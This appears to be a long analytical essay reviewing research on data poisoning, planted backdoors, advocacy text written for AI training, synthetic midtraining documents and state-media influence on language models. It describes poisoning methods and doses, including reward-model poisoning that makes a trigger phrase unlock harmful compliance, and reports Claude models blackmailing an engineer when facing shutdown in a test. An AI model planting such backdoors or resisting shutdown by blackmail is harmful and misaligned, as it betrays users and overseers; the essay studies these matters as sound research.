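A rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere in ordinary text, so the planted documents are practically all the evidence a model has about what should follow it, and adding a billion clean pages would not contradict them. But values such as honesty and views on immigration come up throughout the corpus, so planted text about them has to compete with everything else written on the subject.

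Suppose the learner counts documents, and the existing documents on a policy are evenly split for and against. Planting 250 documents in favour raises its estimate of support from 50 to 60 percent if there are 1,000 existing documents, but only to 50.01 percent if there are a million. But if the planted documents contain a phrase that no other document uses, they are the learner's only evidence about what follows that phrase, in either collection.

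Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael received bird names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use. When Michael asked models trained only on these examples about other things, at most 10 percent of the answers sounded like the nineteenth century. When the training data also included 20,000 examples in which other users received bird names still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 72 percent in one model and 77 percent in another, and stayed low for everyone else.

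Their explanation is that a model trained without the clean examples can attribute the old names to the task of naming birds. The clean examples show that the task stays the same and only the user's name differs. The attack still needed a minimum amount of poison, since with 100 poisoned examples in a training set of the same total size, the rate was only 8 percent.

Backdoors and general shifts also do different damage to value learning. A model with a gibberish trigger has learned the same things about what people want as a clean model, and it departs from them only in circumstances the attacker chose. A general shift corrupts the model's estimate of what people want, so it affects every conversation in which the subject comes up and is easier to notice. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger, and Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones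 on standard tests. Searching the corpus may not help either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues taught models a secret response that never appears in the training text, using less than 0.005 percent of the tokens.

For poisoning without a trigger, most of the evidence suggests that the share of poisoned text matters. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of existing models only on statements about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share of statements that were false. When 10 percent were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5 to 9 percent of cases. This rose to between 27 and 33 percent when half were false, and passed 55 percent when 90 percent or more were false. Even when all the statements were false, the models kept much of their earlier knowledge.

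These were facts, most of which the models already knew, but the result for a planted liking was similar. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a liking for Catholicism planted in fine-tuning data depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, not the number. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that corrupting a larger share of a corpus also does more general damage to a model's language, although they measured only how well the models predicted clean text.

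The finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough to compromise a model applies to triggered backdoors, and nobody has shown that it holds for a general change in a model's values.

### Brand preferences before and after post-training

Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted text with no trigger could change a model's preferences. They chose three pairs of rivals: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions and answers that favoured one side on grounds such as safety, comfort or cost. They planted 40 of these repeatedly in the pretraining text of models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and kept 20 for testing. In the test, they compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the promoted company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped.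 A model with no preference should favour the promoted company about half the time.

The clean 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 52.5 percent of the time. When planted text made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, the rate was 71.5 percent, a shift of 19.0 points. A hundredth as much planted text still produced a shift of 11.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data then removed most of the effect, leaving shifts of 2.6 points at the higher dose and 2.3 at the lower.

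The results before post-training fit the account based on planted text's share of the corpus less well than one might expect. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so one can estimate how much planted text each corpus contained and compare models trained on the same amount of it in corpora of very different sizes.

| Model size (parameters) | Pretraining tokens | Planted tokens | Shift before post-training (points) | Shift after (points) |
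|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

Before post-training, the same amount of planted text had about the same effect in a corpus eleven times as large, much as it does for backdoors. Graf and colleagues did not set out to test this, and the larger model may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Another plausible reason is that few web pages compare Citroen with Renault, so planted comparisons have little competition, and adding pages about other things doesn't change that. The effect probably depends on how much of the text *on that question* an attacker can supply. If so, obscure companies, minor politicians and new controversies are much easier targets than honesty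 or abortion.

Larger models kept less of the shift after post-training, the opposite of the pattern with backdoors. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. The reason isn't clear, but fine-tuning may teach a model to answer in the voice of an assistant, which larger models may separate more cleanly from the voices of people who post comments. Results for different formats of the planted text offer some support for this. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant left a shift of 2.6 points after fine-tuning. The same content without labels, which looks most like an ordinary comment, had shifted the model by 18.2 points before fine-tuning but left no measurable preference afterwards.

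The doses were also large by the standards of comment spam. For the largest model, 0.1 percent of the tokens is about 52 million, or roughly a million comments of the length Graf and colleagues used in their inclusion tests. At their inclusion rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 800 million pages to get that many comments included. Even the lowest dose would require trying about 8 million pages.

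There is not enough evidence to conclude that post-training always removes what a model learned earlier. The remaining shifts are small enough for noise to matter (the middle dose left a larger shift than the highest one did), the models were tiny by current standards, and post-training had only one stage. The synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues added still made a large difference after post-training, though as developers they did not have to get the documents past a filter.

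An outsider has much less control. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes poisoning pretraining data as "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot determine whether the text survives filtering, is selected by a developer, or has the intended effect. The paper also says it is unclear whether the method could instil a sophisticated secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or organisation. Such a loyalty has to produce the behaviour the attacker wants in situations the attacker never wrote about, so it is much harder to instil through planted text than a preference for Boeing.

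### Poisoned preference data

Preference data offers an attacker a more direct route, since there are far fewer preference examples than web pages. The attacker can misreport preferences, as Kleine Buening and colleagues' strategic raters do, but with the aim of planting a behaviour that no rater wants.

The attacker's difficulty is getting access to this data, which developers mostly keep private. One route could be the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data. *AI Integrity* suggests that developers probably vet post-training data less rigorously than pretraining data. If so, poisoned data that gets in is more likely to stay in.

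Much of the work on preference poisoning concerns backdoors. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the data used to train a reward model so that a trigger phrase would make the final model comply with harmful requests. In another attack, RankPoison, a malicious rater reverses the preference labels on selected pairs of responses so that the model gives unusually long answers whenever a prompt begins with a trigger word.

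Poisoning a small share of the preference data can be enough to change a model's behavior. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment in which poisoning 0.5 percent of the data planted a harmful backdoor, and another in which reversing 0.3 percent of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. *PoisonBench* (2024), by Fu and colleagues, compared many models and scenarios. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), *PoisonBench* found a log-linear relation between the poisoned share and the effect, and small additions of poisoned data sometimes caused disproportionately large changes.

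An attacker still cannot easily predict the result. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that a rater can only say which answer is better, and that this choice affects the trained model less directly than a numerical reward does.

The experiment closest to human values used moral stories. For *HistoiresMorales*, Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) translated 12,000 short English stories into French and adapted them to French life. Each story states a norm, describes a situation and offers two ways to act, one moral and one immoral. In one, Tanguy is out with friends when his parents ring. He either answers and promises to call back later, or ignores the call and goes to the bar. The researchers used preference optimisation to train a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to favour either the moral actions or the immoral ones, and measured which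 action it assigned a higher probability in 3,500 other stories.

Training on 84 examples had a visible effect, and after training on 840, the model favoured the chosen side almost every time. The training worked in both directions and in both languages, slightly more easily in English. The two answers in each pair express different values, unlike those in the standard preference data that Bhatia and colleagues tested, so each example carries far more information about values.

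But those 84 examples were all of the model's preference data. The experiment shows how little preference data it takes to change a model's behavior when all the data points the same way, but not that 84 examples hidden in a normal dataset would have any effect. They would make up about 0.03 percent of the 270,000 pairs that Tice and colleagues used.

A version of Mistral trained to follow instructions assigned the moral action a higher probability in only 46 percent of the English stories and 49 percent of the French ones, which is close to chance. When the researchers stated the norm and asked it to choose, it picked the moral action 94 percent of the time in English and 84 percent in French. The poisoning experiment used only the probability measure, which was easy to move because it started near chance. The answers a model gives when asked to choose may be more stable.

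### Political views from text about something else

The purpose of the moral stories would have been clear to anyone who read the training data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used data whose purpose is harder to see. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had each answered three times in dry academic prose, from a right-wing, a left-wing and a balanced perspective. All the answers were factually defensible and passed automated moderation. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on each set of answers.

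The copy trained on right-leaning economics moved to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and the copy trained on left-leaning economics moved to the left. Even answers about holiday planning and food shifted, though answers about things like jigsaw puzzles barely changed. On eight open questions about the model's views of various groups of people, the right-leaning copy gave extreme answers 28 percent of the time, while the original model never did. Putting a few of the training examples in the original model's prompt moved its answers in the same direction, but less far.

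Graham and colleagues conclude that the model infers what kind of person would write such economics answers and then adopts that person's other opinions. In the written record, views on taxation correlate with views on crime, so a model that has learned the correlation can predict one from the other. It can soundly infer what the author of the economics answers probably thinks about prisons, but it errs in adopting those views as its own. Because the model generalizes this way, an attacker's text need not mention the value it is meant to change, and a filter that looks for extreme opinions would find nothing to remove.

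Some of the rightward movement had little to do with slanted answers, because the balanced copy also ended up to the right of the original. Tone also mattered, since the effect shrank when the researchers rewrote the answers in a chatbot's usual style but kept the content the same.

As with the moral stories, the slanted examples made up the whole training set in the main experiment, and the model was trained on them four times. The effect persisted when Graham and colleagues mixed in generic data, but the model was still fine-tuned on a dataset the developer had chosen. The result is most relevant to a company that buys or commissions a dataset without noticing its slant. It gives little reason to think that 200 economics answers scattered across the web would change the politics of a model trained on trillions of tokens.

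Outside such experiments, it is hard to know how often anyone has poisoned a model. *Gaperon* (2025) documents one deliberate, harmless case, in which the developers of a family of French and English models planted two triggers in their own pretraining data for researchers to study. One trigger switches the output from English to French, and the other switches it from English to German. The developers used 25,600 samples for each, about a hundred times the number Souly and colleagues needed, and models of all three sizes learned both. A malicious attacker would have good reason to keep a success secret, and the developer might see no sign of it until somebody used the trigger. Attempts to shift opinion in general are easier to study when the authors publish openly, as many advocates and state-controlled media do.

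## Advocates who write for training data

Many people who want to influence models say so openly, whereas poisoning works best when the developer never finds out. Some writers announce that future models are part of their audience, and some campaigners publish studies of how well their text influences models. Most of them believe what they write, so lying is less of a concern, but a model learning human values from their text still has to estimate how many people agree with them and how strongly.

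### Writing for AI

In the newspaper column *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) advised anyone who posts online to treat AI systems as part of their audience. His main reason was influence. He already used language models at least ten times as much as Google and expected others to follow, so he thought persuading a model even slightly would be worthwhile. He also suggested being nice to the models in case they favour people who praise them, as scholars tend to cite those who cite them, though he called this conjecture.

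The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *You Should Write More Online* that people who stop publishing are erasing their facts, values and preferences from future models. He would pay to have his website included in training corpora, and he reports that some models already slip into the character of a mentor called "Gwern". In an interview quoted in Dan Kagan-Kans's 2025 American Scholar article *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, he compared writing to voting on what AI becomes.

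Much of this should help a value learner. Cowen wants people to tell the machines what upsets them and what they treasure, and someone who does so honestly is acting as a teacher, as in the assistance games described earlier. But Gwern also recommends writing "for the persona you'd like to become", and text written that way describes someone slightly better than its author. And if enough people take Cowen's advice about being nice, compliments to AI will be very weak evidence of what people think of it.

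The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that such writing can do much to change a model's beliefs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* (2025), he imagines publishing a good argument for atheism. He expects it to have no effect, because religion is too sensitive for developers to leave to the corpus, and they will train the model to be neutral. Even without that training, if the model takes a weighted average of everything written about religion, one essay will barely change the result, because the average includes texts from millennia. If the model instead reasons about the question independently, a superintelligence will soon have better arguments than his. Writing for AI can therefore change a model's beliefs only if models fall somewhere between these two cases, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would imply that they do.

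The part of the objection about averaging is strongest for subjects like religion, which people have written an enormous amount about. Graf and colleagues' brand experiments suggested that planted text competes mainly with other text on the same question, and sincere text probably does too. But an essay about a new kind of fish farm might be a tenth of a model's training text on the subject.

The other half applies much more to arguments than to testimony. A superintelligence could construct the case for atheism unaided, but it could not work out by reasoning alone whether Alexander would rather live in a city or by the sea. It would have to ask him or read something he wrote. As a learner gets better at reasoning, it needs advocates' arguments less, but honest reports of what people want remain just as useful. Alexander comes close to this point when he imagines an AI that polls all humans,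 living and dead. He then wonders whether voting requires a whole writing career, since a short list of moral opinions might be enough.

Anyone who accepts the averaging half can still try to shift the average by adding a large volume of text. Alexander calls this the "Silverbook strategy", after Aaron Silverbook, whose project he helped to fund. Alexander had earlier co-written a sceptical post about "hyperstition", the idea that a story can make itself true, and in particular that writing about dangerous AI might produce dangerous AI. The post ended with the question of whether a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would then solve the problem. In his grant announcement, reprinted in *Here's an Idea for You* (2025), Alexander admits that he thought he was joking, then awards Silverbook $5,000 for about five thousand such novels.

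Silverbook's progress report, *Silicon Morality Plays*, describes the resulting 5,000 machine-written novels, which are based on out-of-copyright plots, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion. Later additions brought the project to about a billion tokens, according to Silverbook's funding page, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*. That is 0.007 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus, even if every page gets past the filters, but it is twice the amount of synthetic text that Tice and colleagues used in midtraining. The novels probably won't matter much if they are only posted on the web, though they could if a developer deliberately trains on them. Silverbook reports that some laboratory staff are experimenting with them, and Tice and colleagues thank his team for stories used in part of their work.

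### A Wikipedia campaign for animals

Animal welfare is an unusually well-documented case because a small organisation, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, both promotes the cause to models and measures the results. It is also a promising cause for this kind of advocacy because developers have paid little attention to animals in post-training, so post-training is less likely to overwrite what a model learns about them from its corpus.

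In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers to which Gnauck belongs. The group had made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages, adding sourced material about animals to articles on fast-food chains, supermarkets and politicians. Most training corpora include Wikipedia, and many give it extra weight.

The main test used an attribution method called TrackStar. It estimates how a model's parameters would shift if the model trained on a given passage, does the same for a question, and scores the passage by how closely the directions of the two shifts match. The researchers took 36 of the group's sections on animal welfare and paired each with a section on another subject from the same article, such as the company's history. If the passages were ranked at random, the group's sections would make up 50 percent of the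 top five on average. They made up 68 percent for 80 questions about welfare and 52 percent for 90 other questions about the same companies and people.

This finding shows only that passages about hens are more closely related to questions about hens than passages about store openings are. As Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge, the pool contained no welfare text by anyone else, so the test can't show whether the campaigners' wording mattered or only their subject. The test also didn't compare the campaigners' sections with the rest of the corpus. The score can be calculated for any passage, including one the model has never seen, so a high score doesn't establish that the model learned anything from the edit.

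A second method, MAGIC, estimates how a model's predictions would change if a document were missing from its training. The researchers fine-tuned a model with a billion parameters on 118 of the group's sections and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. In all five runs, the ten documents with the most influence on welfare questions were edits by the group. On the other questions, four to six of the top ten were the group's edits, about as many as expected by chance. This is causal evidence, but it concerns a small model whose fine-tuning data was half welfare text.

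In the third test, the model trained on the group's text was 32 percent better at predicting welfare text than a model trained on the random passages. The second model was 29 percent better at predicting random passages. Models generally get better at predicting the sort of text they train on, without necessarily changing the opinions they express. Brazilek later accepted much of this criticism. With a different co-author, she wrote that such tests do not separate familiarity with a subject's vocabulary from a stance on the subject. When the two of them repeated this kind of test on new passages with matched vocabulary, the differences almost vanished.

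Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the edits have already shaped the leading commercial models. They estimate that the effect is only two to five times weaker in a frontier model than in their experiments, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and train on it repeatedly. But that estimate is based on a comparison of pretraining corpora, whereas their causal evidence comes from fine-tuning data in which half the documents were edits. If the edited sections average 300 tokens, and a developer triples Wikipedia's weight and trains on it three times, those sections supply about 320,000 of 15 trillion tokens, or two in every hundred million.

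An effect on particular facts is easier to believe. Few sources may record whether a certain restaurant chain kept its promise about cage-free eggs, and a chatbot that searches the web will read the article directly. The MAGIC rankings fit this, since the edits that most consistently ranked near the top contained specific commitments, critics and dates, while welfare scorecards and politicians' brief statements of position did not.

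The facts in these edits are sourced and have survived Wikipedia's usual review, so they don't mislead a model that learns from them. The group's values enter through the choice of what to add. A model trained on many restaurant articles with a welfare section will learn to associate restaurants with hen welfare. It could correctly infer that somebody cared enough to edit 115 pages, but not that the public thinks about hens when eating out.

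### Documents written to teach compassion

The organisation has also tried writing training data itself. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used a language model to write roughly 2,500 documents, mostly in the style of institutional reports, that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals.

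They scored the models on their own benchmark, ANIMA, which has 26 questions about situations involving animals. Another language model grades each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it suggests practical ways to reduce harm.

| Further ordinary training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

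The documents' large lead in the first row may partly reflect how much more material that model learned from. It learned from every word of its long documents, while the other model learned only from the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. The first model therefore trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second on 0.19 million, a ratio of 27 to 1. Brazilek and Tidmarsh say that they compared two whole training procedures and cannot isolate the effect of the format.

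The advantage is gone by the last row. Both scores also rose between the second and third rows, although the extra training included nothing about animals. So the benchmark probably measures skill at answering questions as well as concern for animals.

Another experiment offers a better comparison because its control model trained on documents about urban density produced in the same way. The animal-welfare model scored 55.7 percent on ANIMA and the control 44.8 percent. According to Brazilek and Tidmarsh's summary, both models had already been through instruction tuning. The animal-welfare model also showed more compassion towards humans, although its documents never mentioned them. The 11-point effect is much smaller than the 36-point one, but it is easier to attribute to the documents' content.

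It is unclear why this training wore off when the effect Tice and colleagues found lasted through much longer post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that they trained an already instruction-tuned model on their documents, while Tice and colleagues started from scratch. Tice and colleagues also used about a thousand times as many synthetic tokens.

The template for the AI-related documents opens by citing "recent Berkeley research" as showing that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human entities. It then cites an institution, drawn at random from a list of 50, as confirming a further claim. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective, but a name drawn at random is not evidence of what that institution found. The documents also consistently present concern for welfare as leading to greater efficiency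 and innovation, whatever the field. The organisation has published the data openly and describes how it was made, so a careful developer can recognise it. A copy elsewhere on the web without that description would look like a report of real research.

The organisation and a partner, Sentient Futures, also run a website that lets anyone produce such text. A visitor types a prompt about animal welfare or digital sentience, and the site generates an essay or short story in which AI systems protect non-human beings. Each piece takes about thirty seconds, and visitors can generate as many as they like without an account. The software varies the style and setting, removes common signs of machine writing, and scores each piece by how strongly it activates a pattern associated with compassion inside a Llama model. The organisers divide $5,000 in prizes among the highest-scoring pieces. They plan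 to offer the collection to AI laboratories for midtraining.

A laboratory that accepts the collection will know what it contains, but someone who finds the stories elsewhere may not. The features that make the stories good training material also make them poor evidence of what people value. A person may have contributed only a single sentence, and the variation in style makes one person's afternoon of work look like the work of many authors. The prizes go to entries that a Llama model scores as compassionate, so even the prompts may reflect the scoring more than how much the entrants care.

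### Advice to stop hedging

Advocates who write their own text can also adjust its style. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested which stylistic features affect a model most. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, each pair differing in one of ten features, such as emotional words or a first-person narrator. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that didn't. They then tested each copy on 50 questions, each with two prepared answers, one favouring animal welfare and the other acknowledging the concern but deciding against it. A copy's score was the average log-probability per token of the first answer minus that of the second.

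On a Llama model with a billion parameters, passages with confident claims produced a score 0.192 higher than passages with tentative ones. Moral vocabulary raised the score by 0.174, and hedges such as "may" and "possibly" lowered it by 0.142. The advice to writers is therefore to use words like "cruelty" and to write that the animals suffer, not that they may suffer.

The evidence for this advice is thin. On a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the effect of confident claims fell to 0.013, which was not statistically significant, though hedging still lowered the score by 0.095. Both models had favoured the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions before this training. Even the confident passages lowered the Llama model's score, from 0.774 to 0.688, though the tentative ones lowered it further, to 0.496.

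Brazilek and Dunn think the model picks up a position when the writer makes one visible, but in one of their hedging pairs, neither version takes a position on animal welfare. The versions differ only in whether an animal is described as trapped in a ventilation shaft or possibly trapped there. Brazilek and Dunn also note that the pro-welfare answers in their test tend to be phrased as plain statements, while the others contain more concessions. A model trained on plain statements might prefer the pro-welfare answers for their style.

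If many writers followed the advice anyway, a learner would lose information it needs. Suppose 100 people write about whether shrimp feel pain. Thirty are 95 percent sure they do, and seventy are 60 percent sure. If the first group writes "shrimp suffer" and the second writes "shrimp may suffer", a learner can count the two kinds of sentence and estimate that the average confidence is about 70 percent. If everyone drops the hedge and the learner still treats "shrimp suffer" as a sign of 95 percent confidence, it will estimate the average at 95 percent.

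A learner that accounts for the advice can avoid that mistake, but it can't tell which authors are sure when sure and unsure authors write the same sentence. Suppose only half of the unsure authors follow the advice. Of the 65 resulting flat statements, 30 come from people who are sure, so the probability that any one of these authors is sure falls from 100 to 46 percent, and the 30 sure authors lose credibility.

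The advice to cut hedges suits authors who are certain, since hedges in ordinary prose are often just habit, but it makes no exception for authors who are unsure. The 70 percent matters when a machine decides how much expense to accept for the sake of shrimp, and the people best placed to supply it are those who have thought about shrimp and remain uncertain. One of the 13 points in the organisation's own benchmark, ANIMA, is whether an answer avoids unwarranted certainty.

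### Text about how AI behaves

Silverbook's novels and many of the animal-welfare documents describe AI systems, not people. The best evidence that such descriptions affect models is the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Documents about well-behaved AI cut the base model's harmful choices from 45 to 9 percent, while documents about badly behaved AI raised them to 51 percent. They call the harmful effect self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model learns from its training data that AI systems deceive people and grab power, and then behaves accordingly.

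They had written the documents around the scenarios in the test, so they held back a second set of questions for which they wrote no documents. The good examples still cut harmful choices on these questions from 40 to 6 percent, while the bad examples had no effect. But removing most discussion of AI from the ordinary training text, without adding any documents, lowered the rate to 22 percent.

Existing writing about AI seems to make models somewhat worse, at least on this test. Adding more of it made little difference, perhaps because the web already has plenty. These results weakly support the worry that essays about AI risk are dangerous, and they support adding good examples much more strongly. Many of the good examples show an AI system considering the harmful action and deciding against it, so they discuss the danger too.

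Control over timing gives developers a large advantage over everyone else. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of the base model's training. After post-training, this model made harmful choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that had received ten times as much synthetic text spread throughout its training. Unlike outside advocates, developers can decide when a document enters training, choose how much text to add, and skip the filters. In this study, adding the documents lowered average performance on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

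Anthropic uses the method in its commercial models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the company's Claude models from blackmailing an engineer, as they sometimes did in a fictional test where the model faced being shut down. The researchers suspected that Claude was treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving like an AI character from science fiction. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

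Kutasov and colleagues trained models on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation well. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards desired behaviour. The researchers report that Anthropic has used the techniques in their article, which include training on examples of ethical advice, on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. They caution that their tests cover only certain scenarios and that they don't fully understand why the documents work.

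These documents can make a model behave better without being evidence of human values. By Bayes' rule, a text is evidence about what people want only if it would have been less likely had they wanted something else. Anthropic's generator would have written the same stories about kind machines whatever the public thought of such machines. Similarly, an employee handbook changes how staff behave but isn't evidence of what customers want. The stories are good evidence of what Anthropic wants from Claude, though even that is not purely human testimony, since *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

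Training a model on a claim can also make the claim true if it is about AI models. "AI assistants care about animals" may be false when someone writes it and become true of a model that trains on it. Training a model on "Most people care about animals" doesn't make that claim true, unless the model goes on to change people's minds. The animal-welfare documents contain both kinds of claim. Their statements about AI assistants may become true through training, but their statements that concern for welfare makes organisations more efficient are already either true or false, and a model that absorbs false ones has learned something wrong.

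Even a claim about AI may be only partly self-fulfilling. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The models had learned a description of a character without fully applying it to themselves.

### Participation or distortion

The case for advocacy begins with the fact that the written record was never a fair sample, and animals have written none of it. A machine that learns values from human writing will give weight to hens only as far as humans have written about them, so someone who thinks hens matter has few options other than to write. Everyone who publishes influences future models to some degree, and those who refuse on principle to write leave the result to people with fewer scruples. Gwern makes roughly this point when he calls not writing abdication. Kagan-Kans adds that people vote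 without expecting to decide the election, because they think it right to make their wishes known.

Writing for training data is less fair than voting. Each person gets one vote in an election, and everybody knows the election is taking place. In a training corpus, influence grows with the amount of text, so Silverbook can in effect vote 5,000 times, while most people don't know that their writing has any influence. Those who do know are mostly people who read about AI for pleasure, so even their sincere writing over-represents one kind of person.

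Advocates also cannot stop others from using the method. Kagan-Kans reports that public relations firms are already working out how to format text so that chatbots pick it up. If advocates may fairly make 125 edits on behalf of hens, the poultry industry may make as many for itself, provided they are accurate and sourced, and it can pay for far more. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that the same techniques can instil bad values as well as good ones. They want developers to disclose what they add to pretraining data, and a wider range of people to help decide which values go in.

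Alexander's unease comes instead from a distinction he draws between the basic principles that let people with different values live together, such as freedom and fairness, and the particular values each person builds on them. An AI system would already need the basic principles to consult people about their wishes. The particular values by definition should not be imposed on others, so he isn't sure which of his own he ought to promote. When someone with good connections at major AI companies invited him to recommend books for training a model in humanity's collective wisdom, he could not bring himself to name one.

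Alexander's scruple about imposing his tastes seems too strict for a learner that keeps a separate model of each person, as Russell proposes. Such a learner would treat his tastes as information about him, so recording them would impose nothing on anybody. The scruple fits today's language models better, because training merges everyone's text into a single set of dispositions that all users share. An essay that would only inform Russell's learner about its author can therefore influence how a language model treats everyone.

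Whether a text counts as participation or distortion therefore depends partly on the reader, but authors can do a lot to help. One reasonable test is whether a learner that knew exactly how a text came about could still take it at face value. Gwern's signed essays mostly pass, and so do sourced edits to Wikipedia, as long as the learner treats them as facts about restaurants and not as a survey of public concern. A flat statement by someone with private doubts fails, as does a finding credited to an institution picked from a list. A labeled machine-written story passes until someone copies it without the label.

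By this standard, giving labelled text directly to a developer is better than posting it across the web and hoping a crawler will find it. It leaves the written record unchanged and makes someone accountable for the decision to train on the text. However, it also lets a few companies decide whose documents are included.

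## State-controlled media in training data

A government that controls the press can distort the written record without intending to influence machines. Its outlets publish a great deal and rarely charge for it, so crawlers can collect most of it. Other websites copy the articles, and people who want to stay out of trouble adopt the official phrases. Censors remove critical replies and discourage people from writing more of them.

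Deleting criticism can shift the record with less effort than adding praise. Suppose a learner has 600 documents in favour of a policy and 400 against, and estimates support at 60 percent. If censors delete 300 of the critical documents, the estimate rises to 600 out of 700, or 86 percent. A government that could only publish would need 1,800 more favourable documents to get the same result. A careful learner might notice that 1,800 articles are similar and count them as one, but it would need some other source to find out that 300 documents had been deleted.

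### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this process from newspapers to chatbots in six studies. Five are about China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some of the news, which gives researchers text they can trace to its source. The team started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had linked to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both collections state-coordinated media.

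The first study searched CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for Chinese documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. It counted a document as a match when the overlap was large enough that human readers usually concluded that one text had copied the other, or that both had copied a third. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the corpus. The share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, but stayed near the average among documents about football or the weather.

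Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. Most matches shared passages with state articles rather than reprinting them exactly, often on pages that mixed several pieces of content. Waight and colleagues think the main cause is most likely stock official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese internet. A developer who blocked government websites would therefore miss most of this text, and a learner that counts websites would count one department's wording as many independent opinions.

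*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers, reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common in such a corpus as Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure counts state-produced text copied onto any site, but only the Wikipedia text on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was about 12, which is fairer and still large.

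Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the next study tested whether their models had memorised phrases typical of Chinese state-coordinated media. The researchers chose 1,000 such phrases, each twenty words long, and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase and counted how often each model completed it almost correctly. The models did so for between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. This is good evidence that the state media phrases were in the training data. But a model can learn a phrase from a critic who quotes it or from a party newspaper, and it can reproduce the phrase without favouring the party in its other answers.

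### From training text to answers

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from the state-controlled press with similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages that didn't match state-coordinated media. Every copy then went through the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government.

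After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model won almost 80 percent of these comparisons, whereas two equally favourable models would each win half. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the model more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 web pages both answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

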